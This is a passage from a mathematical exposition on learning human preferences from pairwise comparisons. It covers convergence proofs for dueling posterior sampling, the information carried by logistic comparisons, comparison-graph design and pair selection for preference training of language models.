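If the learner has visited a state-action pair $k$ times, the variance of each drawn transition probability for that pair is at most $1/(2(k+1))$. The drawn dynamics therefore converge to the true ones if the learner visits every pair infinitely often. According to Lemma 3, it does, except for pairs that no policy can reach.

Suppose instead that the learner keeps returning to some state but takes a certain action there only finitely many times. Call this state and action pair 1. After the last visit, pair 1 never appears in a difference vector again, so some uncertainty about its utility remains. Eventually, a draw should give pair 1 such a high utility that the best policy under that draw visits it again, which contradicts the assumption that the visits stop.

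To make this precise, Novoseller and colleagues let $\rho$ be the largest expected number of visits to pair 1 that any policy achieves under the drawn dynamics. They consider draws in which the utility of pair 1 is at least $v = h/\rho$ times that of every other pair, and bound the probability of such a draw by

$$P\left(\tilde r_1 > v\,\tilde r_j \text{ for all } j\right) \ge \prod_{j} P\left(\tilde r_1 > v\,\tilde r_j\right).$$

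The bound is valid when the differences $\tilde r_1 - v\tilde r_j$ have no negative correlations, but it can fail otherwise. Take one state, three actions and two steps, so that $v = 1$. Suppose the person has 100 times compared a trajectory that uses action 1 twice with one that uses actions 2 and 3 once each, and has preferred each of them 50 times. With $\lambda = 1$, the posterior is centred on zero and very narrow along (2, −1, −1). Action 1 beats action 2 in half of all draws and action 3 in half of all draws, so the product is 25%. Yet action 1 beats both in only 2.2% of draws, because its utility is nearly fixed at the average of the other two. (When the options are single items compared in pairs, such as the three drinks, the correlations are never negative and the bound holds.)

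The threshold $v$ is also too low to guarantee that value iteration returns the policy that visits pair 1 most. Suppose that in a two-step episode pair 1 has a drawn utility of 2 and no other pair exceeds 1. One policy takes a first step worth 0 and then reaches pair 1 with certainty, for a total of 2. Another takes a first step worth 1, then reaches pair 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise earns 1, for an expected total of 2.9. Value iteration returns the second policy, even though it visits pair 1 less often.

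A weaker claim is enough to repair both steps. The learner needs only a policy with a reasonable chance of reaching pair 1, as the second policy has here, not the one that visits it most. Given the other utilities in a draw, $\tilde r_1$ is normal with variance $\beta_n^2/m$, where $m$ is the diagonal entry of $M_n$ for pair 1. This entry and the rest of its row stop changing after the last visit to pair 1. The other utilities lie within a fixed multiple of $\beta_n$ at least half the time. So for any number $K$, the probability that $\tilde r_1$ is at least $K$ times the absolute value of every other utility stays above some fixed positive number in every later round.

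With $K = 4h/\rho$, the chosen policy makes at least $\rho/2$ expected visits to pair 1 under the drawn dynamics. Those dynamics are nearly correct for every pair that the learner keeps visiting, and they keep $\rho$ bounded away from zero because the learner already has a route to the state in question. The policy's chance of reaching pair 1, or another supposedly abandoned pair, is therefore also bounded away from zero. Because this happens repeatedly, the learner cannot have abandoned all of these pairs, so Lemma 3 holds.

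### Setting aside directions that don't affect choice

The next step removes the irrelevant directions, such as the all-ones vector and the robot's exposure to rain. By Lemma 8, once the drawn dynamics are accurate enough, removing these components from a draw barely changes the value of the resulting policy. The rest of the proof then considers only the relevant directions (Remark 1).

Lemma 8 has a gap when the dynamics are unknown. It relies on a bound for utility vectors of length one, but the drawn utility vectors can reach length $\beta_n$ in directions without data. The errors in the drawn dynamics must then shrink faster than $\beta_n$ grows, but Lemma 3 doesn't give a rate for how fast they shrink. The gap disappears if the learner knows the dynamics from the start, as assumed in the rest of the argument here.

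The restriction also treats every eigenvector of $M_n$ as relevant. This is harmless for the all-ones vector, which is always an eigenvector. Other eigenvectors can mix rain with relevant directions, because two trajectories can differ in rain by luck. But the expected amount of rain is the same under every policy, so adding any multiple of the rain direction to a relevant direction leaves the expected difference between two policies unchanged. The addition therefore cannot cancel the information their comparison provides.

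### Why the weakest direction cannot stay weak

The main part of the proof also works by contradiction. Suppose that $\beta_n^2/\mu_n$ stays above some constant $\alpha > 0$, and let $v_n$ be the relevant direction in which $M_n$ has its minimum eigenvalue. A draw then has a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt\alpha$ along $v_n$, and its standard deviation along any other eigenvector is no larger than along $v_n$.

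Lemma 9 shows that draws often point almost entirely along $v_n$. For any number $a$, the component of the first draw along $v_n$ exceeds $a$ times each of its other components with probability at least

$$c(a) = P\left(z_0 \ge \frac{b(1+a)}{\sqrt\alpha} + a\max_j |z_j|\right) > 0,$$

where the $z$'s are independent standard normal variables and $b$ bounds the length of the ridge estimate. The second draw is equally likely to point the opposite way, and the two draws are independent. This step needs no product bound on correlated variables, because the components of a draw along the eigenvectors are independent.

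The bound $b$ comes from Lemma 2, but there is also a direct proof. The ridge estimate is a weighted average of the exact solutions to every choice of $d$ independent equations. Each equation either sets the utility difference for one kind of comparison equal to the average answer to that comparison, or sets one utility to zero. There are finitely many ways to choose the equations, and the average answers lie between −½ and ½, so the solutions are bounded, and so is the ridge estimate.

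Lemma 10 shows that the two draws produce a useful comparison. The first draw's policy nearly maximises the total of $v_n$ along a trajectory, and the second's nearly minimises it. These totals differ for every relevant direction, and because the unit vectors form a closed and bounded set, the difference has a positive minimum, so the expected size of $x_n^\top v_n$ is at least some constant $c' > 0$. In the café, if the learner has little data on coffee against juice, one draw will often put coffee first while the other puts juice first, and the person will compare those two.

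In Lemma 11, Novoseller and colleagues cover the unit sphere with $K$ small patches, because the weakest direction can change from round to round. Some patch contains the weakest direction in at least $n/K$ of the first $n$ rounds. Directions in the same patch are nearly parallel, so the data gathered along them accumulate, and $\mu_n$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. But $\beta_n^2$ grows no faster than $\log n$, so the ratio cannot have stayed above $\alpha$.

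This shows only that the ratio gets arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and it could still rise in between. Novoseller and colleagues try to rule this out by claiming that, if the ratio failed to converge, rounds with a high ratio would recur at a steady rate. But those rounds could keep occurring while becoming rarer and rarer.

One can close this gap by looking back from any round $n$ in which the ratio is at least $\varepsilon$. Over the preceding $(\log n)^2$ rounds, $\mu_n$ was never higher than at round $n$, and $\beta_n^2$ rose by at most a multiple of $\log\log n$. Unless $\beta_n^2$ is itself at most a multiple of $\log\log n$, the ratio therefore stayed above a smaller constant throughout those rounds. The learner would then have added roughly $(\log n)^2$ to the minimum eigenvalue, except with a probability that shrinks faster than any power of $n$. But when the ratio is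 at least $\varepsilon$, the minimum eigenvalue is at most a multiple of $\log n$. If $\beta_n^2$ is that small, the same argument works over the whole history.

The ratio therefore tends to zero with probability one. Lemma 5 then implies that the drawn utilities converge to the true ones in the relevant directions, which is Proposition 2. The qualification "with probability $1-\delta$" is unnecessary here too, because Lemmas 9 to 11 do not use the confidence ellipsoid.

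Theorem 1 follows. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a positive gap in value between the best policy and the next best. A draw produces the best policy once its estimate of every policy's value is within half that gap of the true value. The probability that a draw is this accurate tends to one.

### Two options and a million rounds

The proof by contradiction gives no rate of convergence. The linear growth in Lemma 11 occurs only under the assumption that the lemma refutes, and actual growth can be far slower.

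Suppose there are two options, with utilities that differ by $\Delta = 0.2$. Under the linear link the person picks the better one 70% of the time, so an answer has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Take an ordinary Gaussian posterior with this variance and a flat prior. After $N$ informative comparisons, a draw of the difference has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$. If the estimate is correct, each draw favours the worse option with probability

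$$q = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt N}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The person sees two different options only if the draws disagree, so

$$\frac{dN}{dn} \approx 2q(1-q).$$

This is an approximation, because it treats the estimate as always correct and $N$ as growing smoothly. In a real run, a few unlucky answers can make both draws favour the worse option for a long time.

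Solving the equation gives $N \approx 102$ after a million rounds. In the other 999,900 or so rounds, the learner compares an option with itself. For very large $n$, $N$ approaches $(2\sigma^2/\Delta^2)\log n$, which means about 24 more informative comparisons for each tenfold increase in rounds. The standard deviation of a draw approaches $\Delta/\sqrt{2\log n}$. If the learner had compared the two options in every round, the standard deviation after a million rounds would be about 0.0005 instead of 0.045.

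Samples from the widened posterior disagree with each other more often. The table uses the same approximation for both posteriors. For the widened one, it uses $\lambda = 1$, $R = \tfrac12$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $S = 0.5$, where $S$ bounds the length of the weight vector.

| Rounds | Informative comparisons, ordinary | Standard deviation of a draw, ordinary | Informative comparisons, widened | Standard deviation of a draw, widened | Standard deviation of the estimate, widened |
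|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 0.077 | 250 | 0.14 | 0.029 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.051 | 1,260 | 0.066 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 102 | 0.045 | 1,880 | 0.055 | 0.011 |

Widening the posterior gives the learner about 18 times as much data after a million rounds, but does not make its draws more accurate. The learner keeps testing until the spread of its draws is small compared with the gap, and how small it must be depends mainly on the number of rounds. The extra data does make the centre of the posterior more accurate, with an error about four times smaller than with the ordinary posterior. The centre is therefore a better estimate of the utilities than a draw.

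The condition in Lemma 5 still holds, even though $\mu_n$ grows slowly. With only two options, $\beta_n^2$ depends on the number of informative comparisons rather than the number of rounds, so it grows much more slowly than $\mu_n$.

### Extra information from random transitions

In an environment with random transitions, two runs of the same policy can produce different trajectories. Suppose the best route for a delivery robot passes through a crowded lobby, where it has to wait on half of its trips. Even long after both draws agree on this route, one run will include a wait and the other won't in about half of all rounds. After a million rounds, the person has made about 500,000 comparisons that bear on how much they dislike waiting.

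These comparisons don't help with actions that the best policy never takes. To learn about a different route, the learner still needs a draw that favours it, and such draws become as rare as in the two-option case.

Chance does affect the widened posterior indirectly. The comparisons in the lobby keep adding data, so $\beta_n^2$ grows like $\log n$ in every direction. The learner tests an inferior option roughly $2\beta_n^2\log n/\Delta^2$ times, so the number of tests grows like $(\log n)^2$, compared with $\log n$ under an ordinary posterior.

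This matters for Lai and Wei's condition, which here requires the minimum eigenvalue to grow faster than $\log n$. The widened posterior meets this condition, but the ordinary posterior falls just short. The ordinary posterior has only Sternby's guarantee, which holds for almost every possible value of the true utilities, provided that the posterior is exact.

### Low regret against full recovery

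In their Theorem 3, Novoseller and colleagues also bound the regret of Dueling Posterior Sampling after $T$ steps, with an asymptotic rate of $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$, where $S$ is again the number of states. The average loss per step therefore tends to zero.

Low regret limits how much a learner can find out. Suppose there are finitely many options with fixed outcomes, and the best one beats every other by at least $\Delta$. Every informative comparison includes at least one inferior option and adds at least $\Delta$ to the regret, so the number of informative comparisons is at most the regret divided by $\Delta$. With two options, the variance of the estimate is at least $\sigma^2\Delta$ divided by the regret. In the example above, sampling from the ordinary posterior loses about 20 units of utility over a million rounds, and its standard deviation of 0.045 is about the smallest possible with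 that much regret. Sampling from the widened posterior loses at least 370 units.

Kalkanlı and Özgür (2020), in *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling*, prove that if the average regret of posterior sampling tends to zero, its probability of choosing the best option tends to one. They assume that rewards are numerical, the set of options is countable, and the truth is drawn from the prior.

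In their proof, the probability of choosing each option equals the posterior probability that the option is best, which is a martingale, so it converges. If the limit for an inferior option were positive, the learner would keep choosing that option at a steady rate and the learner's average regret would not vanish. Each limit is therefore 0 or 1. The same reasoning applies to each of the two draws in a comparison, but only for the exact posterior. Draws from the widened posterior don't match the posterior probabilities, so that case still requires the longer argument of Novoseller and colleagues.

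Kalkanlı and Özgür show with a counterexample that the martingale is essential. They take any learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$ and make it choose one fixed inferior option in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. There are only about $\sqrt T$ such rounds, so the regret still grows like $\sqrt T$. But the learner chooses the inferior option infinitely often, and its choices never converge.

Neither result shows how accurately the learner knows the utilities. Kalkanlı and Özgür cite earlier work showing that, for independent options with success-or-failure rewards, posterior sampling tries each inferior option at most on the order of $\log T$ times. The same logarithm appears in the two-option calculation.

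#### Options that vary continuously

With a continuous range of options, the learner can test alternatives close to the best one while losing little utility. Suppose the options are all the unit vectors in a plane and the person's weight vector $r$ has length ¼. The best option points in the direction of $r$, and the best option under a draw points in the direction of the draw. If the draws scatter by a small angle $\tau$, the two chosen options differ by about $\tau$ perpendicular to $r$, but each has only about $\tau^2/8$ less utility than the best option.

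For an ordinary posterior with noise variance ¼, the sideways eigenvalue $\mu$ satisfies $d\mu/dn \approx 8/\mu$, which gives $\mu \approx 4\sqrt n$. After a million rounds $\mu$ is about 4,000, far larger than for the two-option learner. Regret grows only like $\sqrt n$.

Information grows more slowly along $r$ itself, where two nearby options differ by only about $\tau^2$. The square of this difference, $\tau^4$, shrinks like $1/n$, so the squared differences add up to a multiple of $\log n$. Rare draws that point the opposite way also add only on the order of $\log n$. The learner therefore finds out quite quickly which option the person likes best, but learns much more slowly how strong the person's preferences are. Numerical rewards would avoid this problem, because each trial of a good option would also provide information along $r$.

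### Directions that the learner stops testing

Posterior sampling with a Gaussian posterior never abandons an identifiable direction completely, but other ways of choosing comparisons can. Suppose the person has compared tea with juice once. With $\lambda = 1$, the posterior variance of tea minus juice is 0.667 times the noise variance. If every later comparison is between coffee and tea, this figure falls to 0.600 and no further, however many comparisons follow. It falls slightly because comparing coffee with tea lets the learner apply its prior information about coffee to tea.

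The posterior can therefore still change along a direction that the learner doesn't test. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, give an example with four items. Someone prefers A to B and C to D, and then prefers B to C. The last answer raises the estimate for A and lowers the estimate for D, although neither was part of that comparison. But indirect evidence like this can't bring the variance along an untested direction to zero unless that direction is in the span of the ones the learner keeps testing.

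The study's learner searches a large pool for the best $k$ items, using pairwise comparisons and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Each round, it scores every possible question and asks the one with the highest score, with no random draws. The score is how much the question should reduce the expected loss from placing items on the wrong side of the cut-off, per unit of evaluation cost.

Goldberger and Rudi prove that the expected loss from choosing the wrong items tends to zero as the budget grows. They require a link function that is continuous, symmetric, strictly increasing and log-concave, and an approximate posterior whose mean and covariance eventually track the exact ones.

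The proof resembles that of Lemma 11. Suppose the questions asked infinitely often failed to cover all differences between items. Their scores would tend to zero, because there would be little left to learn from them, while the score of some neglected question would stay above a positive constant. The rule would eventually ask the neglected question, which is a contradiction. The repeated questions must therefore span every direction orthogonal to the all-ones vector, and the posterior variance vanishes in all of them. This is the strongest form of recovery, and it is possible because the learner is not penalized for asking about poor items along the way.

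The same paper describes a rule that lacks this property. The knowledge gradient policy scores each question by how much its answer is expected to improve the selection if the learner had to choose immediately afterwards. One yes-or-no answer can move the estimates only a limited amount, so if the current top $k$ are far enough ahead, no single answer can change the selection. Every question then scores zero, even when the true top $k$ are still uncertain, and the learner needs a fallback rule, such as choosing questions at random.

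### Adding designed comparisons

A learner can combine posterior sampling with comparisons chosen for the information they provide. The schedule that Kalkanlı and Özgür use as a counterexample works well for this. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the learner asks about a pair chosen for its information instead of using its posterior draws, and it updates a single posterior with the answers from all rounds.

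If the designed rounds cycle through all pairs of a finite set of options, $\mu_n$ grows at least like $\sqrt n$ whatever the person answers. This is faster than $\beta_n^2$, so Lemma 5 applies directly, without Lemmas 9 to 11. In the two-option example, a million rounds include 1,000 designed comparisons. They reduce the standard deviation of an ordinary posterior from 0.045 to about 0.014 and raise the loss from about 20 to about 200. The extra regret grows like $\sqrt n$, the same order as the bound in Theorem 3.

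The learner can also choose the designed pairs adaptively. The posterior variance of the utility difference in a comparison $x$ is proportional to $x^\top M_n^{-1}x$, so a natural choice is the pair with the largest value. After 100 comparisons of coffee with tea and one of tea with juice, with $\lambda = 1$, the values are 0.010 for coffee–tea, 0.600 for tea–juice and 0.606 for coffee–juice. The learner should therefore ask about coffee and juice, which the person has never compared. When there are too many options to check every pair, the learner can use posterior draws to shortlist promising options and apply the same criterion within the shortlist. The draws focus the questions on options that might be best, and the criterion avoids comparisons whose answers the learner can already predict.

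The design matrix depends on which pairs the person compares but not on the answers, so a learner using the ridge formula can plan several comparisons at once. It adds the first pair to $M_n$, recomputes the variances and then picks the second. Goldberger and Rudi build their batches in a similar way. Under their probit link the covariance depends on the answers, so after choosing each question they replace the covariance with its expected value. Without this step, the learner would score each question as if it were the only one in the batch and could ask several questions that reduce the same uncertainty.

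## Proofs for logistic preferences and flexible reward models

The proofs so far use the linear link, but most work on language models uses the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model. With the logistic link, the condition for convergence is almost the same, but the learner can need far more data because a comparison carries little information when one option is much better than the other.

### How much a logistic comparison is worth

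Set the temperature to 1 and write $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ for the logistic curve. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the person chooses the second option in comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i = \sigma(r^\top x_i)$ be the probability of choosing it. The log-likelihood of the answers is

$$\ell_n(r) = \sum_{i\,:\,z_i=1}\log p_i \;+ \sum_{i\,:\,z_i=0}\log(1-p_i) .$$

The slope of the logistic curve is $p(1-p)$, so the gradient of the log-likelihood simplifies to $\sum_i (z_i - p_i)\,x_i$. Differentiating again and changing the sign gives the information matrix:

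$$J_n(r) = \sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top .$$

This is the design matrix without its ridge term, with each comparison weighted by $p_i(1-p_i)$. The weight is largest, at ¼, when the person is equally likely to choose either option.

| Utility gap | Probability of choosing the better option | Weight | Comparisons needed to match one even comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
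| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 38 |

With the linear link, by contrast, lopsided comparisons are more informative than even ones. For any link, the information in one answer is the squared slope of the link divided by $p(1-p)$. The linear link with $c = 1$ always has slope 1, so a comparison the person decides the same way 90% of the time gives 11.1 units of information, while an even one gives 4. The logistic link differs because its curve flattens near 0 and 1, where a large change in utility barely alters the choice rate.

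For a finite set of options with fixed utilities, every logistic weight lies between some positive number $\gamma$ and ¼. The minimum eigenvalue of the information matrix is therefore between $\gamma\mu_n$ and $\mu_n/4$, where $\mu_n$ is the minimum eigenvalue without the weights or the ridge term. Both eigenvalues grow at the same rate, so the weights change the speed of learning but not whether the data suffice.

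Proofs usually ensure that $\gamma$ is positive by assuming that the utilities are bounded. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026), which ranks language models from human comparisons, makes this assumption. If no utility is larger than $B$ in absolute value, no gap between two utilities exceeds $2B$. Even $B = 2.5$ allows a gap of 5, where the weight is 0.0066.

### When the estimate is finite

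Suppose the café adds vinegar to its menu, and the person's utility for it is 5 below their utility for tea. In 100 comparisons of tea with vinegar, there is a 51% chance that they choose tea every time. If they do, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. It takes 447 comparisons to have a 95% chance that they choose vinegar at least once.

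In 1957, Lester Ford gave the general condition for the likelihood to have a unique finite maximum, up to a constant added to every utility. However the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other at least once. If the first group has won every comparison between the groups, raising all its utilities by the same amount makes those answers more likely and leaves the others unaffected, so the likelihood has no finite maximum. If no answers compare the two groups, the likelihood has no unique maximum, because each group's utilities can be shifted separately without changing it.

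Three answers can satisfy the condition for three drinks, for example if coffee beats tea, tea beats juice and juice beats coffee. The estimate then rates all three drinks equally. Even a hundred answers don't satisfy the condition if all of them have coffee beating tea or tea beating juice.

Ford's condition depends on both which pairs the person compares and which options win. With logistic choices, either option in a pair can win, so the condition eventually holds if a chain of repeatedly compared pairs links all the options.

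A Gaussian prior keeps the estimated utility gap finite, but the size of the estimate then depends on the prior. If someone chooses tea over vinegar 100 times in a row, the posterior for the gap peaks at 3.9 when the gap's prior variance is 2, and at 7.8 when it is 200.

### The shape of the comparison graph

The comparisons form a graph, with a point for each option and a line between every two options that the person has compared. If each option has its own utility, the unweighted matrix $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ is this graph's Laplacian matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, with a constant eigenvector. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is positive only if the graph is connected, and measures how well connected it is.

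Nihar Shah and colleagues showed in 2016 that the eigenvalues of the Laplacian govern how accurately any method can estimate the utilities. Accuracy can differ greatly even among connected graphs. The table shows four ways to spend 6,300 comparisons on ten options of roughly equal utility. The last row compares all pairs within each of two groups of five, plus one pair that links the groups.

| Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | $\lambda_2$ | Standard error in the weakest direction |
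|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs | 140 | 1,400 | 0.053 |
| One option with each of the others | 700 | 700 | 0.076 |
| A chain, each option with the next | 700 | 69 | 0.24 |
| Two groups of five, joined by one pair | 300 | 90 | 0.21 |

In the chain, the estimated gap between the first and last options is the sum of nine separately estimated gaps, so their errors add up.

The logistic weights can make a weak link between groups of options weaker. Suppose that every option in the first group of five has a utility 5 higher than every option in the second. The 300 comparisons on the joining pair then carry only as much information as eight comparisons between options of equal utility, and only about two of the 300 are likely to favor the worse option. The standard error in the weakest direction rises from 0.21 to 1.1.

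### The error bound for fixed data

Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved a widely used bound for the maximum-likelihood estimate in 2023. Let $\Sigma_n$ be the average of the matrices $x_i x_i^\top$, let $S$ bound the length of the true weights, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ that the allowed utilities permit. For any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

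$$\|\hat r_n - r\|_{\Sigma_n + \lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda S^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant.

The first term under the root comes from comparing the log-likelihood's curvature with the noise in its gradient. The average log-likelihood curves downwards by at least $\gamma\Sigma_n$ everywhere in the allowed region. At the true weights, its gradient has mean zero and a covariance of at most $\Sigma_n/(4n)$. The noise can therefore move an estimate from the truth by at most about $\sqrt{d/n}/(2\gamma)$ in the $\Sigma_n$-norm. The factor $1/\gamma$ is about 5 when gaps are at most 1, and about 150 when they can reach 5.

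The norm on the left weights each direction by how much the data cover it. For a direction that the person's comparisons never test, the left side contains only $\lambda$ times the squared error, so the bound on the error is at least $CS$. This is no improvement on the assumption that the weights have length at most $S$.

This gap matters when the learner acts on its estimate. Suppose the person compares coffee with tea 100 times and juice with tea once, and juice wins. Juice has a 43% chance of winning that comparison even if tea's true utility is 0.3 higher. Maximising the likelihood then raises juice's estimated utility as far as the bound $S$ allows, so a learner that chooses the option with the highest estimate serves juice. Zhu and colleagues showed that this rule can fail in this way. They instead choose the option with the highest pessimistic estimate, which penalises options that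 the data cover poorly.

### Choosing pairs for a language model

If the error depends on which pairs people compare, a developer can choose the pairs to reduce it. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study a developer who generates many responses to each prompt and can afford human labels for only some pairs. The developer fixes a probability distribution $D$ over pairs in advance and samples $n$ pairs from it.

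The developer then trains the model by direct preference optimization, which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, the model before this training. The utility that a trained policy $\pi$ implies for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt. The goal is to maximise expected utility minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, a measure of how far the two distributions differ.

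Let $J^\star$ be the highest achievable value of this objective and $J(\hat\pi_n)$ the value after training. Han and colleagues prove that, for large enough $n$,

$$J^\star - J(\hat\pi_n) \le \frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma_D$ is the expected value of $gg^\top$ for a pair drawn from $D$, where $g$ is the gradient of the pair's utility difference with respect to the model's parameters. The dagger denotes inversion only in the identifiable directions. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the optimal policy.

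The trace has a simple meaning when there is one prompt and each response has its own utility. It is proportional to

$$\sum_{a<b}\pi^\star(a)\,\pi^\star(b)\,V_{ab},$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the optimal policy and $V_{ab}$ is the variance, in units that ignore the logistic weights, of the estimated difference between responses $a$ and $b$. The design should therefore make the differences between likely responses most accurate.

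Suppose the optimal policy serves coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and juice 10%. With $\beta = 1$, splitting comparisons evenly over the three pairs gives a trace of 0.54. Drawing both drinks from the policy, without repetition, gives 0.57 because it rarely compares tea with juice. The best design puts 51% of comparisons on coffee and tea, 27% on coffee and juice and 21% on tea and juice, and gives 0.50. Even a drink that the policy seldom serves should appear in a good share of comparisons, since indirect comparisons help to estimate the other utilities.

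#### What the bound requires

When utilities are linear in known features, Han and colleagues require

$$n \ge \frac{8G^2}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_D)}\,\log\frac{\dim H}{\delta},$$

where $G$ bounds the length of $g$, $H$ is the space of identifiable directions and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the minimum eigenvalue over $H$. This ensures that the random sample of pairs provides at least half the expected information in every direction, with probability $1-\delta$. For ten options, $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it means about 370 comparisons if the design spreads them over all pairs and about 7,600 if it uses a chain.

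For models with nonlinear utilities, the requirement grows with the inverse square of the minimum eigenvalue. The chain's eigenvalue is about 20 times smaller, so this part of the requirement is about 400 times larger. A further condition ensures the estimate is close enough to the truth for the local argument to apply.

Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same trace. Averaged over a smooth prior, no method that uses the same labelled pairs can do better than a constant times $\mathrm{tr}(I\Sigma_D^\dagger)/n$. The two bounds match only up to constants that contain the logistic weights. In the upper bound for linear utilities, the constant includes $1/\gamma^2$, which is about 22,600 if gaps can reach 5. The design criterion gives a comparison with a gap of 5 the same weight as an even one, although it is less informative.

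The optimal design also depends on the unknown optimal policy, so the developer has to use the reference policy instead. The resulting loss is bounded by a factor that depends on the distance between the two policies. In simulations with known utilities, the substitute design did almost as well as the true optimal design, and sampling pairs according to the reference policy did worst. On Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, Han and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 available pairs. At both sizes, GPT-4.1, acting as judge, chose the model's responses more often when the design had picked the pairs than when the selection was arbitrary. This comparison evaluates the trained policy and doesn't show whether the implied utilities were right.

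### When the posterior becomes Gaussian

All these bounds concern an estimate, whereas posterior sampling acts on draws. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem connects the two. Under its conditions, the exact posterior approaches the Gaussian distribution

$$\mathcal N\left(\hat r_n,\; J_n(\hat r_n)^{-1}\right),$$

where $\hat r_n$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate. "Approaches" means that the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of utilities tends to zero.

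We can see why by expanding the log-likelihood around its peak. The quadratic term gives the Gaussian. If information grows in proportion to $n$, the posterior concentrates on a region whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. In that region, the cubic term is at most about $n\times n^{-3/2} = 1/\sqrt n$, so it vanishes as $n$ grows. The prior density is almost constant over such a small region, so it cancels out.

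The theorem requires a correct preference model, a fixed number of parameters, and a prior density that is continuous and positive at the true parameter values. Those values must not lie on the edge of the allowed region. Information in every identifiable direction must grow as comparisons accumulate. The constant that can be added to every utility without changing the preferences is unidentifiable and must be removed first.

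When these conditions hold and the comparisons are fixed in advance, the estimate's error and the draws' deviations from the estimate have the same covariance in the limit. A draw therefore has twice the expected squared error of the estimate. In the setting of Han and colleagues, where utilities are linear, acting on a draw instead of the estimate would about double the expected loss, and the same design would minimise the loss in both cases.

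#### How large a sample has to be

The number of comparisons can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the Gaussian approximation. Suppose the person compares two drinks 100 times and chooses each one 50 times. With a flat prior on the utility gap, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.201, compared with 0.200 for the Gaussian.

Now suppose they choose tea over vinegar 99 times out of 100. The Gaussian is centred on 4.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so its central 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 6.6. The exact posterior has a long upper tail, and its interval runs from 3.3 to 8.3. About 13% of exact draws lie above the Gaussian interval. The accuracy of the Gaussian approximation depends on how often the less likely answer occurs, which is 50 times in the first case and once in the second.

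A Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred on the peak of the posterior, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature there. It is popular because exact logistic posteriors have no simple formula. It has the same limit as the exact posterior if its centre differs from the maximum-likelihood estimate by much less than the width of the posterior, and if its curvature approaches the information matrix. Both hold for linear utilities with a fixed Gaussian prior under the conditions above. But the approximation can misstate the uncertainty badly, as it does for vinegar, when the exact posterior is not yet close to Gaussian.

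Learners that choose their own comparisons reach this limit slowly. The two-option learner in the previous section made only about 100 informative comparisons in a million rounds. The rule that picks the pairs does not enter the likelihood, so the posterior formula stays the same. But the information matrix now depends on the answers, and the estimate need not have the Gaussian error that the theorem gives for fixed data. A 95% posterior region may then contain the truth less than 95% of the time. Sternby's martingale argument for convergence still applies because the posterior is exact.

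### Utilities that are not linear

A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, so there is no fixed design matrix. Han and colleagues note that the gradient $g$ for a pair therefore depends on the current parameters, so a pair can be informative at one setting and uninformative at another. The curvature of the loss also has an additional term that multiplies errors in predicted probabilities by second derivatives of the utility difference. Finally, the loss can have several minima. To rule out convergence to the wrong one, they assume that the expected loss has a unique minimiser.

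A neural network generally violates this assumption unless its parameters are restricted. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output the same, so different parameters can produce identical utilities. This is harmless if the goal is only to recover the utility function, but sampled parameters need not converge even when the utilities do.

Some structured models still allow proofs about individual utilities. Li and colleagues arrange the scores of language models in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. They assume the table has low rank, meaning a few shared abilities explain all the scores. A table of ten tasks and thirty models has 290 free scores after removing one constant per task, but only 74 free parameters if its rank is 2. Comparisons on one task therefore help estimate scores on another.

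Their first-stage estimate has a small average error over the whole table, but its errors can still be large for a few models. Two further rounds of logistic fitting limit the largest error. This works partly because they assume that every task, and every pair of models within it, appears at a comparable rate, so the comparisons test every identifiable direction.

#### Counting possible surprises

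For general classes of utility functions, two measures of complexity replace the design matrix. One is the bracketing number, which measures how many functions one has to distinguish. A bracket is a pair of functions, one above the other and never more than $\omega$ apart, and the bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets that covers the class. If three drinks have utilities between 0 and 1, brackets of width 0.1 divide each utility's range into ten intervals, so $10^3 = 1{,}000$ brackets are enough. The bounds use the logarithm of the bracketing number, which is at most about 6.9 in this example. For utilities linear in $d$ features, the logarithm is $d$ up to logarithmic factors.

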